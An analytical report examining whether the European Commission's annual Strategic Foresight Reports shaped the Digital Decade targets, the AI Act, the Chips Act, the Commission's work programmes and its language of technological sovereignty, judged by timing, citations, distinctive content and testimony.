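# The influence of the European Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports on EU digital and AI policy

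## What are the Strategic Foresight Reports, and how are they meant to reach policy?

The Strategic Foresight Reports are papers in which the European Commission, the body that proposes the European Union's laws, examines long-term trends and what the EU should do about them now. The Commission has issued five since 2020. Each is a communication, a non-binding document that sets out the Commission's thinking, so a report can affect EU law only by influencing what the Commission later proposes. Over the same years, the EU set goals for digital skills, infrastructure, business and public services by 2030 (the Digital Decade targets) and passed one regulation on artificial intelligence (the AI Act) and another to strengthen semiconductor supply (the Chips Act). The evidence on whether the reports shaped any of this consists of the Commission's statements about them and the dates, citations and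 contents of the reports and policies.

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. Practitioners set out plausible futures and check how today's policies would hold up in each. The European Commission distinguishes this from predicting what will probably happen. Standard methods include horizon scanning, which is the search for early signs of change, and megatrend analysis, which is the study of long-term driving forces that are already visible and that experts expect to shape the coming decades. The Commission tracks fourteen megatrends, including "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity". Practitioners also write scenarios, which are short, internally consistent accounts of how the world might look at a date such as 2040.

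The Commission practised foresight before it began publishing Strategic Foresight Reports in 2020, and had a foresight unit under Jacques Delors, its president from 1985 to 1995. In her *Mission letter* of September 2019, Ursula von der Leyen (2019) told Maroš Šefčovič, the vice-president-designate for foresight, to produce a yearly report "to help us adapt and improve our priority-setting". Presenting the first edition a year later, in *College read-out on the first-ever annual Strategic Foresight Report*, Šefčovič (2020) described the Commission's earlier foresight as piecemeal and "largely kept at arm's length from the political level".

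### Who makes them, and what they cover

The Secretariat-General, the department that serves the Commission's President, coordinates the work. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, supplies the methods and runs the studies. A commissioner is politically responsible for it. Šefčovič held this role first, and Glenn Micallef, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport, has held it since 2024. The change of portfolio may matter. Along with foresight, von der Leyen had given Šefčovič better regulation, the talks with other EU institutions on annual programming, and a part in developing the Commission's work programme. He was therefore responsible for the report and also involved in the processes that would carry it into policy. Micallef's portfolio combines foresight with youth, culture and sport, and the Commission describes his foresight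 task as spotting trends and technology developments that will affect future generations.

National governments take part through the EU-wide Foresight Network. Each government names a "Minister for the Future", and these ministers meet informally at least once a year. In its questions and answers on the 2021 edition, the European Commission gave them the task of agreeing with the Commission on the main priorities of the foresight agenda. The Parliament and other EU institutions contribute through a joint body, the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS).

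The editions differ a good deal in how closely they bear on digital policy.

| Edition | Theme | Digital content |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2020 | Resilience after COVID-19 | Digital resilience is one of four dimensions, with passages on cyberattacks, rural broadband, data and AI. |
| 8 September 2021 | The EU's capacity and freedom to act | Data, AI and other advanced technologies, semiconductors included, form one of ten areas for action. |
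| 29 June 2022 | The green and digital transitions together | The subject is what digital technology can do in energy, transport, industry, construction and agriculture, the sectors that emit most. |
| 6 July 2023 | Sustainability and wellbeing | Digital technology is marginal in an edition about the social and economic side of sustainability. |
| 9 September 2025 | "Resilience 2.0" | AI appears as a general-purpose technology, alongside a warning about dependence on foreign digital services. |

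In 2024, when one Commission gave way to the next, no edition appeared, although the mandate was for a yearly report.

The Commission chose some of these themes well in advance. Its 2020 report listed open strategic autonomy (the Commission's phrase for acting independently where necessary while staying open to trade and cooperation) and the "twinning" of the green and digital transitions as topics for study. These became the subjects of the next two reports.

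### One foresight cycle, step by step

The Commission put its template for a foresight cycle, which can take up to a year, in a footnote to the 2020 edition. Participants first diagnose how past developments led to the present, then examine where current trends lead if nobody acts and consider alternative futures. Next they work out shared visions and roadmaps with timetables, choose a pathway, and define indicators so that they can correct course.

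For the 2021 edition, the JRC worked for nine months with more than a hundred experts and stakeholders on how the EU could act more independently by 2040, according to the European Commission's *Looking at the future of EU’s Open Strategic Autonomy*. The study covered geopolitics, technology, the economy, the environment and society. A footnote in the European Commission's *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* (2021) lists the steps in this process.

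A literature review came first, to collect what researchers already knew about the EU's strengths, dependencies and weak points.

The JRC study *Shaping and securing the EU's open strategic autonomy by 2040 and beyond* also used a Delphi survey, which the European Commission (2025) defines as a structured survey of experts about possible long-term developments. Classically, respondents answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the other answers, and may revise their own in a further round. This is meant to keep the most senior participant from deciding the outcome. According to the study's abstract, experts rated and ranked a set of "forward-looking issues" by their relevance to the EU's autonomy. The ranking records which issues the experts thought important and does not estimate how likely they are to arise.

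The survey's respondents included the Commission's own departments and the EU's diplomatic service, as well as academics, companies, civil society groups and international institutions. Policy can therefore influence foresight as easily as the reverse. An official already working on a law could say in the survey that the law's subject was important, and that subject could then appear in the report as a finding.

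In participatory workshops, experts and stakeholders also built four scenarios for the EU's place in the world in 2040: Green Leadership, Complex Prosperity, Economic Growth Above All, and Retreat Inwards. The Commission consulted the member states and discussed the work with its ESPAS partners. This process produced two documents, and a policymaker may well have read only one of them. The JRC's study contains the scenarios and the Delphi results. The much shorter communication, which the commissioners adopted on 8 September 2021, sets out four global trends and ten areas for action.

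Only some editions had a cycle like this behind them. On the European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports* page, the JRC presents its own foresight studies for only 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 study involved more than 200 participants, and the 2023 study built four scenarios for a climate-neutral EU in 2050, each with a path for getting there. The first edition was partly a plan for how to do foresight in future. The latest, the European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), relied on existing strategies, a public call for evidence and consultations. The Commission called that edition "transitional" and promised to use the full range of methods from 2026.

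### The promised channels

In 2020 the Commission named the routes by which the reports would reach policy. Future editions would "aim to feed into" three things:

- the State of the Union address, the speech in which the President sets out priorities to the European Parliament each September;
- the Commission Work Programme, the yearly list of initiatives the Commission plans to propose;
- multiannual programming, the planning that looks several years ahead.

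Foresight in general would also be added to the Better Regulation toolbox, the manual officials follow when they prepare or review legislation. The toolbox governs impact assessments, which the Commission publishes with major proposals to analyse a problem and the policy options for addressing it.

The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2020) on the first edition replaced "aim to feed into" with the firmer "will inform", and the JRC's page now states that the reports "inform" the work programmes. None of these statements gives an example of an initiative that was added to a programme because of a report, so they should be read as descriptions of purpose rather than as findings.

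The toolbox sets out more procedure than any other channel. Foresight entered the Better Regulation guidelines in 2021, according to Anghel (2024), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) gives it a separate chapter, Tool #20, with three steps. Officials first identify which megatrends or scenarios affect the problem. They then work out how these would change the problem, and for whom, and adjust the policy objectives to match. Last, they design options that would still work under the changed conditions, and consider whether an option might itself alter a trend. EIPA, an institute that trains public officials, tells them to use foresight in the problem, objectives and impacts sections of an impact assessment.

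Two features of Tool #20 limit how far it can bring the Strategic Foresight Reports into policy. First, it gives officials wide discretion. They should take account of megatrends, but scenarios are optional, and the findings need to enter the assessment only "in a proportionate way". Second, and more important, it refers officials to the JRC's list of megatrends, existing scenarios and a handful of studies, but not to the annual reports. The toolbox therefore promotes foresight as a method. A paragraph on hyperconnectivity in an impact assessment shows that officials followed the toolbox, but not that they had seen the 2021 report.

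Šefčovič illustrated the value of foresight with the Commission's favourite early example, the 2020 action plan on critical raw materials, for which a foresight study had examined supply and demand risks up to 2030 and 2050. This is decent evidence that foresight studies can inform policy, but the Commission adopted the plan before the first Strategic Foresight Report came out, so the reports cannot have influenced it.

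### Four tests of influence

A resemblance between a report and a later law is weak evidence that the report influenced the law, since the Commission wrote both the report and the legislative proposal. Four tests provide better evidence: whether the report came first, whether the later document cites it, whether the later document contains something specific that first appeared in the report, and whether people involved say the report mattered.

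Timing is most useful for ruling out influence. A published report cannot have shaped a decision that the Commission had already taken, although a department could have picked up an idea early, because drafts and workshop results circulate inside the Commission for months before publication. The fact that a law came after a report is very weak evidence of influence, since every EU law of 2023 came after the 2020 report. Major proposals first go through consultation and an impact assessment, so a report published a few weeks before a proposal comes too late to influence the main choices. Šefčovič said that the Commission had timed the first edition to inform the State of the Union address, which von der Leyen gave one week later.

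A citation of a Strategic Foresight Report in a policy document shows that the drafters knew of the report and thought it worth mentioning, and sometimes which claim they took from it. It cannot show that they would have written anything different without the report. Commission staff routinely cite earlier Commission papers to show that a proposal fits existing policy, and they can add such a reference on the last day of drafting. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a report had no influence, since an official may have used the JRC's study and cited that, or cited nothing. The reports themselves also draw on existing policy. The 2021 edition took its statement that the EU would have its first computer with quantum acceleration by 2025 from the Commission's own Digital Decade plan, published in March of that year.

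Distinctive content is the hardest of the four to check, but the strongest evidence when found. It means a figure, category or proposal unusual enough to trace. The 2021 edition, for example, projects that the number of connected devices worldwide might grow from 30.4 billion in 2020 to 200 billion in 2030. If the same two figures appeared in a later impact assessment, and in no official paper before the report, they probably came through the report. General themes such as skills, trust or resilience can't be traced this way. The test depends on how thoroughly someone has searched the earlier documents, and it can't rule out that both texts drew on a third one nobody has found.

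The remaining kind of evidence is testimony, the only kind that can cover conversations nobody recorded. Its weight depends on who is speaking. Šefčovič said in 2020 that strategic use of foresight could be "a true game-changer", but he was the commissioner in charge of it and was talking about the future. An official who drafted a law, had no stake in the foresight programme and could name the clause that foresight changed would be far more persuasive. A lack of such testimony is only weak evidence against influence, because few officials ever explain in public where an idea came from.

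The hardest problem for all four is that a report and a policy can have a common source. In July 2019, von der Leyen presented political guidelines with six headline ambitions to the Parliament, and told the commissioners to focus their work on them. The first Strategic Foresight Report opens by invoking the same guidelines. If the guidelines promise a policy, a report recommends it two years later, and the Commission proposes it the year after that, the drafters may even cite the report, but the Commission would have made the proposal without it.

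Von der Leyen's letter to Šefčovič used the phrase "twin digital and climate transitions" before the transitions became the whole subject of the 2022 edition, so the phrase alone is not evidence that the edition influenced a law. The JRC's researchers also used back-casting for the 2022 study. They took the goals of the European Green Deal, the Commission's climate and environment programme, as given and worked back from them to identify what would help or hinder. Because the goals were an input to the study, finding them in its conclusions does not show influence.

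The 2025 edition has even more sources that may also have shaped EU policy directly. The Commission based the edition on its own recent strategies and on three outside reports, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi and the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö. If the 2025 edition repeats one of Draghi's proposals and that proposal later becomes law, the credit belongs to Draghi.

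## Did the reports shape the Digital Decade targets, the AI Act and the Chips Act?

Only the 2020 and 2021 Strategic Foresight Reports came out early enough to affect what the Commission proposed in these three areas. The Digital Decade targets first appeared together in March 2021, in the European Commission's *2030 Digital Compass* (2021). The Commission proposed the AI Act six weeks later and the Chips Act in February 2022. Its *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021), a study of the goods and technologies for which the EU relies on other countries, had already examined chip supply. The timeline shows these documents alongside the political decisions that led to them.

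| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | In her political guidelines, von der Leyen promises AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes a digital strategy and a White Paper on AI. |
| 9 September 2020 | The Commission publishes the 2020 Strategic Foresight Report. |
| 16 September 2020 | Von der Leyen calls for digital goals for 2030 in her State of the Union address. |
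| October 2020 | The EU's national leaders ask the Commission for a Digital Compass and a study of strategic dependencies. |
| 9 March 2021 | The Commission publishes the Digital Compass. |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| 5 May 2021 | The Commission publishes the dependencies study. |
| 8 September 2021 | The Commission publishes the 2021 Strategic Foresight Report. |
| 15 September 2021 | Von der Leyen announces a Chips Act in her State of the Union address. |
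| 8 February 2022 | The Commission proposes the Chips Act. |
| December 2022 | Parliament and the Council make the Digital Decade targets law. |
| September 2023 | The Chips Act enters into force. |
| 2024 | Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act. |
| 3 June 2026 | The Commission proposes Chips Act 2.0. |

Given these dates, the reports could have had some influence. Both came out a week before a State of the Union address, and the Commission launched the 2030 digital goals in the 2020 address and the Chips Act in the 2021 address. This timing fits the Commission's plan to feed the reports into the speech, but with only a week between them, any influence must have come through drafts. The departments that commented on those drafts probably also supplied ideas for the speech.

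### The Digital Decade targets

In the Compass, the European Commission traces the targets to von der Leyen's 2020 speech and to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. *European Commission publishes Communication*, by the law firm Wiggin, gives the same origins and adds the February 2020 digital strategy. If the 2020 foresight report shaped the targets, it probably did so through the speech.

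The European Commission's 2020 report and von der Leyen's speech overlap only in part. The speech emphasised a European cloud, ethical AI, a secure digital identity for everyone, and better data, supercomputing and connectivity. The report's digital chapter covers most of these topics. It describes a cloud infrastructure as the first step towards making the most of European data, and it documents the rural broadband gap. In 2019, fixed networks capable of gigabit speeds reached 44% of all households but only 20% of rural ones. However, the chapter doesn't mention a digital identity or set numerical goals for 2030, and such goals were the core of what became the Digital Decade.

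The Commission also explained where several of the targets came from. The goal of basic digital skills for 80% of adults came from a social policy plan it had adopted five days before the Compass. The goal of gigabit connections for all households continued a plan from 2016. For ICT specialists, the Commission started from the 7.8 million who worked in the EU in 2019 and a growth rate of 4.2% a year. At that rate the EU would have about 12 million in 2030, well short of the projected need for 20 million, which became the target. The Commission did this simple forward-looking analysis without drawing on a Strategic Foresight Report.

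Two footnotes in the Compass refer to the reports. One lists the forthcoming 2021 edition among several actions to strengthen open strategic autonomy. The other mentions that the 2020 edition had announced "resilience dashboards", sets of indicators of how well countries can cope with shocks and long-term change. The Commission added that the digital dashboard would provide "complementary insights". It did not use either reference to justify a target.

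The Commission tracks the Digital Decade targets with indicators similar to those in the 2020 report's digital dashboard, but this does not show that the report influenced the targets. Both sets draw on the Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI), which the Commission has used since 2014 to compare countries' digital progress. For the dashboard, the Commission took DESI indicators such as digital skills and added others that the pandemic had made important, such as teleworking and e-health.

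The European Commission's Compass uses a different monitoring system from the dashboard. Each year the Commission measures how far the EU is from fixed targets and gives "traffic light" scores. A country could therefore be blue on the dashboard and still be far from the 2030 targets. Both systems use DESI, which is older than either, but the Compass did not adopt the dashboard's own method.

In other cases, content clearly moved from the targets into the reports. The best example concerns a computer with quantum acceleration, meaning one that uses quantum effects to speed up certain calculations:

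1. In March 2021, the Commission included in the Compass, as a "proposed level of ambition", that Europe would have its first such computer by 2025 and be at the cutting edge of quantum capabilities by 2030.
2. In September 2021, in a chapter on global trends, the European Commission wrote in its foresight report that the EU "will have" this computer by 2025 and could reach the cutting edge by 2030 if investment followed. A footnote gives the Compass as the source.
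3. In December 2022, Parliament and the Council put the quantum target into law.

The target came first, and the Commission then restated it as a forecast in the 2021 report. Because the report and the 2022 law mention the same machine and the same dates, someone who compared only those two documents could reasonably conclude that the forecast had led to the target.

The 2021 report also cites the Compass for its estimate that online health care and monitoring could save up to €120 billion a year. The Compass had taken that figure from a McKinsey report of September 2020. The 2021 report's main warning about data, that foreign cloud companies hold most of what Europe produces and profit from it, also closely follows a passage in the Compass.

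The December 2022 law mostly enacted targets that the Compass had already set, so even a reference to foresight in its preamble would be weak evidence that foresight shaped them. The targets are still law, and a review is planned.

### The AI Act

In its 2020 report, the European Commission wrote that "a horizontal framework on AI is needed", meaning common rules for all sectors. It said this was necessary to respect fundamental rights and to create enough trust for citizens to use AI. Seven months later it proposed such a framework.

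The order of events is weaker evidence of influence once the earlier steps are included. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019. The White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, also on grounds of rights and trust, and the public consultation on it closed in June 2020. So in its September foresight report, the Commission was recommending a law it was already preparing. The report's digital chapter cites the digital strategy that the Commission had published on the same day as the White Paper.

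The recommendation is also too general to trace in the AI Act. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on high-risk systems and requires transparency from some others. The report's digital chapter contains no such scheme. Its other points on AI are about uncertain effects on employment, a shortage of skills, and possible uses in developing vaccines and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. Even if the Act's impact assessment cited the report, that would be weak evidence that the report shaped the Act.

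The 2021 report came more than four months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so it could have influenced only the changes that Parliament and the Council made later. In the report, the Commission treated AI largely as a matter of international competition. It judged the EU's capabilities in AI, big data and robotics to be similar to Japan's and behind those of the United States and China. It also urged the EU to "safeguard its leading edge" in trustworthy AI and to compete to be first in setting AI standards. Both judgements can be true if the EU leads in rules and lags in technology, but the Commission gave no evidence that the EU led in trustworthy AI.

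The most important change legislators made to the AI Act was to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. The Commission's proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended use and did not regulate these models. Neither the 2020 report's digital chapter nor the 2021 report's chapter on data and AI discusses them, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, an early example, by mid-2020.

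Testing the planned rules against an unexpected change in technology would have been very useful, though it would be unfair to criticise the Commission for failing to predict ChatGPT. A scenario in which one model served thousands of purposes would have exposed the weakness of rules that depend on intended use. Those two chapters offered legislators no help with this problem.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

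### The Chips Act

The Commission said in July 2023 that foresight had "inspired specific action", including support for the Chips Act and for a law on critical raw materials. The statement appeared in questions and answers that the news site EUbusiness republished in *2023 Strategic Foresight Report* (2023). The Commission did not list the AI Act or the Digital Decade targets among its examples.

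This account comes from the Commission, which runs the foresight programme, and it is vague. It covers all the Commission's foresight work, including horizon scanning and the use of foresight in impact assessments, as well as the annual reports. The Commission did not name a study that had helped, or a part of the Chips Act that would have been different without foresight.

The 2021 report came before the Chips Act proposal. In the report's only paragraph on semiconductors, the European Commission warned that limited production capacity could threaten supply. It noted that the EU was home to a crucial supplier of chipmaking equipment but lagged in making advanced chips. It proposed tighter screening of foreign takeovers of European production capacity, investment in research and development, and "favourable conditions across the value chain".

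The Chips Act has three parts, or "pillars", which the Commission explained in a staff document, the European Commission's *A Chips Act for Europe* (2022):

- The Chips for Europe Initiative supports research and innovation, for example through a shared design platform and pilot lines, where companies can test new manufacturing methods.
- A security-of-supply framework aims to attract investment in factories.
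- A monitoring and crisis-response system coordinates the Commission and the member states when supply is at risk.

The report's call for research investment matches the Chips for Europe Initiative. Its phrase "favourable conditions" could describe the Chips Act's framework for factories, but it could also describe almost any industrial policy. None of the report's remedies corresponds to the Act's monitoring and crisis-response system, and the report's most specific remedy, screening takeovers, is not one of the Act's pillars. The test of distinctive content therefore provides little evidence that the report shaped the Act.

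The European Commission's dependencies study is a more likely source. National leaders had asked for it, and it came out four months before the 2021 report. The study examined trade in more than 5,000 products and found 137, in the most sensitive sectors, for which the EU depended heavily on imports. It classed 34 of these as especially vulnerable because alternatives were scarce. It also identified microelectronics as a weakness and reviewed semiconductors in a section of about ten pages. The study mentions the 2020 foresight report as background and refers to the coming 2021 edition, but the 2021 report took the figure of 137 products from the study and cites it in a footnote.

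The Commission considered the Chips Act too urgent for an impact assessment and instead published a staff document three months after the proposal. Officials therefore skipped the stage at which, under the Better Regulation toolbox, they are meant to consider megatrends and scenarios.

The first five chapters of the staff document, which cover the chip shortage, the world market and trends in technology, do not cite any Strategic Foresight Report. They cite the Digital Compass for the goal of doubling the EU's share of world chip production by 2030. The staff document puts Chinese investment in chips under the "Made in China 2025" plan at $150 billion, while the 2021 foresight report puts it at more than $200 billion, so the staff document's figure apparently comes from another source.

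The staff document analyses the future at length, but most of its market forecasts come from industry bodies, consultancies and research firms. In it, the European Commission described AI as one of the main drivers of the chip market until 2030 and expected sales of AI chips to grow by more than 40% a year. This makes it more useful on AI than the 2021 foresight report, whose paragraph on semiconductors does not mention AI. Officials who already had detailed forecasts for their own industry had little reason to consult a general report.

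The shortage is also a simpler explanation for the Act than a study of trends to 2050, because idle car factories made the importance of chips obvious. To illustrate how badly the lack of chips had hurt the industry, the European Commission cited car production in Germany, which was 34% lower in 2021 than in 2019. The Commission had also supported chipmaking well before the first foresight report. In December 2018, it approved national aid for a joint microelectronics project, and the total rose to as much as €1.9 billion once Austria joined in 2021.

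The Commission's 2023 statement could still be true. Foresight workshops may have helped officials from different departments agree that chip supply was a strategic problem, and those officials would have had no particular reason to cite a workshop.

The Chips Act is still in force, but in June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace it with Chips Act 2.0. This time it prepared an impact assessment, the *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Its section on political context refers to a joint call from all 27 governments and a letter in which 54 members of the European Parliament asked for a focus on AI chips. The section does not mention any Strategic Foresight Report, although five were available by then. The Commission goes on to discuss Draghi's report on competitiveness at some length, including his proposal for a dedicated EU semiconductor budget.

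The section on political context also includes forecasts that reach well into the 2030s. In one, world sales of chips for humanoid robots grow from €360 million in 2024 to €4.7 billion in 2035 if the robots are adopted quickly. The Commission took this forecast from a market study, though how a new technology might change demand over a decade is a typical foresight question.

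## Did they shape the work programmes and the language of technological sovereignty?

The Commission named a foresight report only twice in the main texts of its work programmes for 2021 to 2025, and only once connected the report to a particular initiative. The reports' influence should be easiest to see in the work programme, a yearly list that the Commission usually publishes in October, a few weeks or months after the foresight report that is meant to inform it.

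| Programme | Foresight in the main text | Connected initiative | Announced before the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (October 2020) | Names the 2020 report in a general statement | None | – |
| 2022 (October 2021) | One general sentence on foresight, no report named | None | – |
| 2023 (October 2022) | Names the 2022 report in the digital chapter | Critical raw materials act | Yes, in May 2022 |
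| 2024 (October 2023) | No mention | None | – |
| 2025 (February 2025) | No mention | None | – |

The European Commission's *Commission Work Programme 2021* (2020) came out six weeks after the first foresight report. In the introduction, the Commission wrote that its work would "continue to be informed by strategic foresight" and that the report had shown the importance of resilience. In the digital chapter, it announced goals for 2030 and a law on AI without mentioning the report in connection with either. The AI law isn't among the 44 numbered entries in the annex of new initiatives, presumably because the Commission was already preparing it.

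In September 2021 the European Commission said that its foresight agenda would be "informing Work Programme initiatives for next year". Six weeks later it published its *Commission work programme 2022* (2021), which does not name the 2021 foresight report. The programme included the Chips Act, which the Commission justified by a chip shortage that was already slowing production and by the EU's dependence on very few foreign suppliers. The 2021 report contained a similar warning about chips, so the drafters had an obvious opportunity to cite it. A missing citation is usually weak evidence that a report had no influence, but it is a little stronger here because the Commission had just said that its foresight work would inform the programme.

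The exception is the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2023* (2022). In its digital chapter, the Commission wrote that the 2022 report had underlined the need to speed up the green and digital transitions together. "To that end", it would propose a critical raw materials act to secure the minerals that both transitions need. However, the plan to legislate predates the report. The Commission had promised legislation on critical raw materials six weeks earlier, in May 2022, in REPowerEU, its plan to end the EU's dependence on Russian energy. Von der Leyen announced the act by name in her State of the Union address that September.

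The 2022 report therefore did not start the act, though it may have strengthened the case for it. The JRC's specialised work on raw materials is a more likely influence, since it had examined supply and demand risks as early as 2020. The same chapter of the 2023 programme also contains two much more speculative plans, for virtual worlds such as metaverses and for rules on hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport system. The Commission did not credit foresight with either, although they are the plans on the list that foresight would most naturally have inspired.

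The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2024* (2023), titled *Delivering today and preparing for tomorrow*, doesn't mention foresight. In it the Commission reported that it had delivered more than 90% of the commitments in von der Leyen's 2019 political guidelines. The Commission described its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), the first of her second term, as "framed by" her new guidelines and her letters to the commissioners.

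The Commission published its next work programme in October 2025, six weeks after the 2025 foresight report. *Speech by President von der Leyen in the European Parliament plenary debate* describes the programme in much the same way, as carrying out the guidelines members had voted on, adjusted to changed circumstances. Six weeks is too short to develop a major initiative from a published report, so a citation of the 2025 report in the programme would mainly show that the drafters knew of it.

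The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) also uses the President's priorities to track the Commission's work. The second von der Leyen Commission had announced more than 400 initiatives by the end of August 2026. EPRS's *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026) sorts them under her seven priorities and places almost half under the first, prosperity and competitiveness.

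The digital plans in the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) also come under that priority. The Commission will review the Digital Decade targets and propose a broader "digital transformation package" to reflect recent developments. On AI, it plans:

- a blueprint for industrial AI in five sectors: health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space;
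- measures to strengthen Europe's position in the "AI stack", the layers of technology that AI depends on, from chips to data and computing power;
- new funding instruments, above all equity, to support the necessary investment;
- work on AI in the cultural and creative sectors, including support for creators and the ethical use of AI.

Neither the programme's introduction nor its section on prosperity refers to foresight. The review of the targets comes from the 2022 law that enacted them, which required the Commission to review them by June 2026.

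Judging the reports by these lists could miss some of their influence. The European Commission said in its *2020 Strategic Foresight Report* (2020) that it would hold foresight exercises "to inform major initiatives planned in the Commission Work Programme". If an initiative is already planned when the exercise begins, foresight can change its design without having put it on the list. Any such change would have to be looked for in the impact assessment, because it would not show in the work programme.

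### Foresight in impact assessments

In its Better Regulation toolbox, the Commission asks officials to consider megatrends in these assessments, but the toolbox does not refer them to the annual reports. In 2020 the Commission also promised to use foresight to check whether existing laws were still "fit for the future".

The two Chips Act proposals offer little evidence that this worked, but two proposals for one industry can't represent all EU legislation. A count across many assessments would be more informative, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board is well placed to make one because it already checks their quality. The count would need to separate assessments that merely include a paragraph on megatrends from those in which officials dropped or redesigned an option because it would fail in a plausible future. Even a high count would measure the use of foresight in general, not the influence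 of the annual reports.

The Commission's interest in foresight seems to have faded. In the 2022 work programme it wrote that foresight would help make regulation future-proof. A year later it wrote that foresight would equip it "with the necessary tools to tackle any future uncertainties". It gave no example in either statement of a law that foresight had improved. In the corresponding chapters for 2024 and 2025, the Commission concentrated on simplification and cutting administrative burdens by at least 25%.

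The European Commission's use of "stress-testing" shows the same change of emphasis. In the 2025 work programme, the term meant going through existing laws to find rules to simplify and costs to cut. In the foresight report seven months later, it referred to the separate exercise of checking whether policies would hold up under future shocks and examining their effects on the EU's autonomy.

### Where the language came from

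Technological sovereignty was on von der Leyen's agenda before the first foresight report. In her July 2019 guidelines she wrote that it was not too late "to achieve technological sovereignty in some critical technology areas". The Commission treated it as an existing agenda in the 2020 report. At the report's launch, Šefčovič spoke of "boosting our open strategic autonomy" and building a "digitally sovereign future" (EUbusiness, 2020). The Commission had already used the phrase "open strategic autonomy" in June 2020, when it opened a review of its trade policy.

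The 2021 report arguably did more to develop these ideas. Building on the JRC's study of autonomy, it linked digital sovereignty to the EU's ability to store, extract and process data while protecting security and fundamental rights. Officials who wanted to know what the slogans might mean in practice would have found it more helpful than the 2019 guidelines.

The report may have helped spread the phrase "open strategic autonomy", which does not appear in the main text of the 2021 work programme but appears twice in the 2022 programme, published shortly after the report. However, the drafters could also have taken it from the Commission's trade strategy of February 2021 or the Digital Compass of the following month. Neither use in the 2022 programme concerns digital technology. One is about protecting EU companies from the effects of foreign sanctions, and the other is about medicines.

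The phrase appears once more in the 2023 programme, in a passage on the single market. It no longer appears in the main text of the 2024 programme, where the Commission refers to its Economic Security Strategy instead.

The word "sovereignty" also entered a commissioner's title in September 2024, when von der Leyen chose Henna Virkkunen as Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. The Commission published no foresight report that year, and the 2023 edition had little to do with digital technology. Von der Leyen's 2019 guidelines are a simpler explanation for the title than the foresight reports, since she wrote the guidelines and also created the post.

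By 2025 von der Leyen preferred the word "independence". According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a booklet on the Commission's second year, she opened her September 2025 address with the call "This must be Europe's independence moment". The phrase became the title of the 2026 work programme. According to EUbusiness' *EU Commission sets out 2026 work programme* (2025), she also described that programme as a step towards a "more sovereign Europe". In the 2027 programme, the Commission calls independence "our priority for Europe's economy".

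The new slogan did not come from the foresight report, although the Commission published the 2025 edition only a day before the speech. The noun "independence" appears once in the report, in a remark about what many countries could gain from the green transition. The Commission preferred older terms, writing repeatedly of "open strategic autonomy" and urging the EU to strengthen its "technology sovereignty in crucial domains". It also cited the JRC's 2021 study on autonomy. If the reports had set the President's vocabulary, the new word should have been prominent in this edition.

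The reports therefore mostly repeated language von der Leyen and the Commission already used. The 2021 edition gave that language more substance and may have made it more familiar inside the Commission, but it coined neither of the main terms.

### What the 2025 report added on AI

The 2025 report goes much further on AI than the digital chapters of 2020 and 2021. The European Commission described AI as a "force multiplier" that could give many more people capabilities once limited to governments and experts, including advanced bioweapons, cyberattack tools and autonomous surveillance. Its source was an essay mainly about AI's benefits by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The Commission also warned of disruption to jobs, political manipulation with deepfakes, and the power of a few global companies over research and policy. One of its examples of dependence was cloud computing,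 where three American companies control around 70% of the EU's infrastructure.

The Commission concluded that AI called for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes". That is a sensible use of foresight, but the report contains no such scenarios. It does not cover, for example, how EU policy would cope if AI replaced much office work within five years, or if the United States restricted access to its best models.

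The recommendations combine industrial policy with safety. The Commission wanted the EU to ensure that companies could safely develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI in Europe. It also called for strategic autonomy in AI research, infrastructure and foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. It said the EU should assess and reduce the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

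Most of the industrial part was Commission policy at least seven months before the foresight report came out. Von der Leyen's guidelines of July 2024 included "AI factories", which give start-ups and industry access to supercomputers, and an Apply AI strategy to encourage businesses and public services to use the technology. The Competitiveness Compass of January 2025, the Commission's plan for a more competitive economy, added "AI gigafactories", much larger computing centres for training advanced models. The work programme of February 2025 then listed an AI Continent Action Plan, a Cloud and AI Development Act and a Quantum Act.

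In the report, the Commission praised the existing gigafactories measure and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as "promising examples" of a smart and strategic approach. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Commission could have used foresight to test these measures, for instance by asking whether the gigafactories would still be worth building if training methods changed or chips became scarce, but the report contains no such test.

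Its treatment of risk differs more from the Compass, which is about growth and productivity. Even here the Commission was partly following existing law, since the AI Act, adopted in 2024, already mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models.

Three ideas in the report are unusual enough to look for in later policy. The first is international governance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The Commission grouped it with human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and the reflection of sunlight to cool the planet, and called for a precautionary approach to all four. It did not propose a treaty, an institution or a date. The second is that privacy rights may need to extend to neural data, which wearable devices can collect from a person's nervous system and others could use for political persuasion.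 The third is to use public-private partnerships for digital platforms and AI in public services, based on the EU's experience with its IRIS² satellite network.

None of the three appears among the AI plans in the prosperity section of the 2027 work programme. That section's plans for chips, data and computing power match the report's call for autonomy in AI infrastructure, but they match the February 2025 programme just as well.

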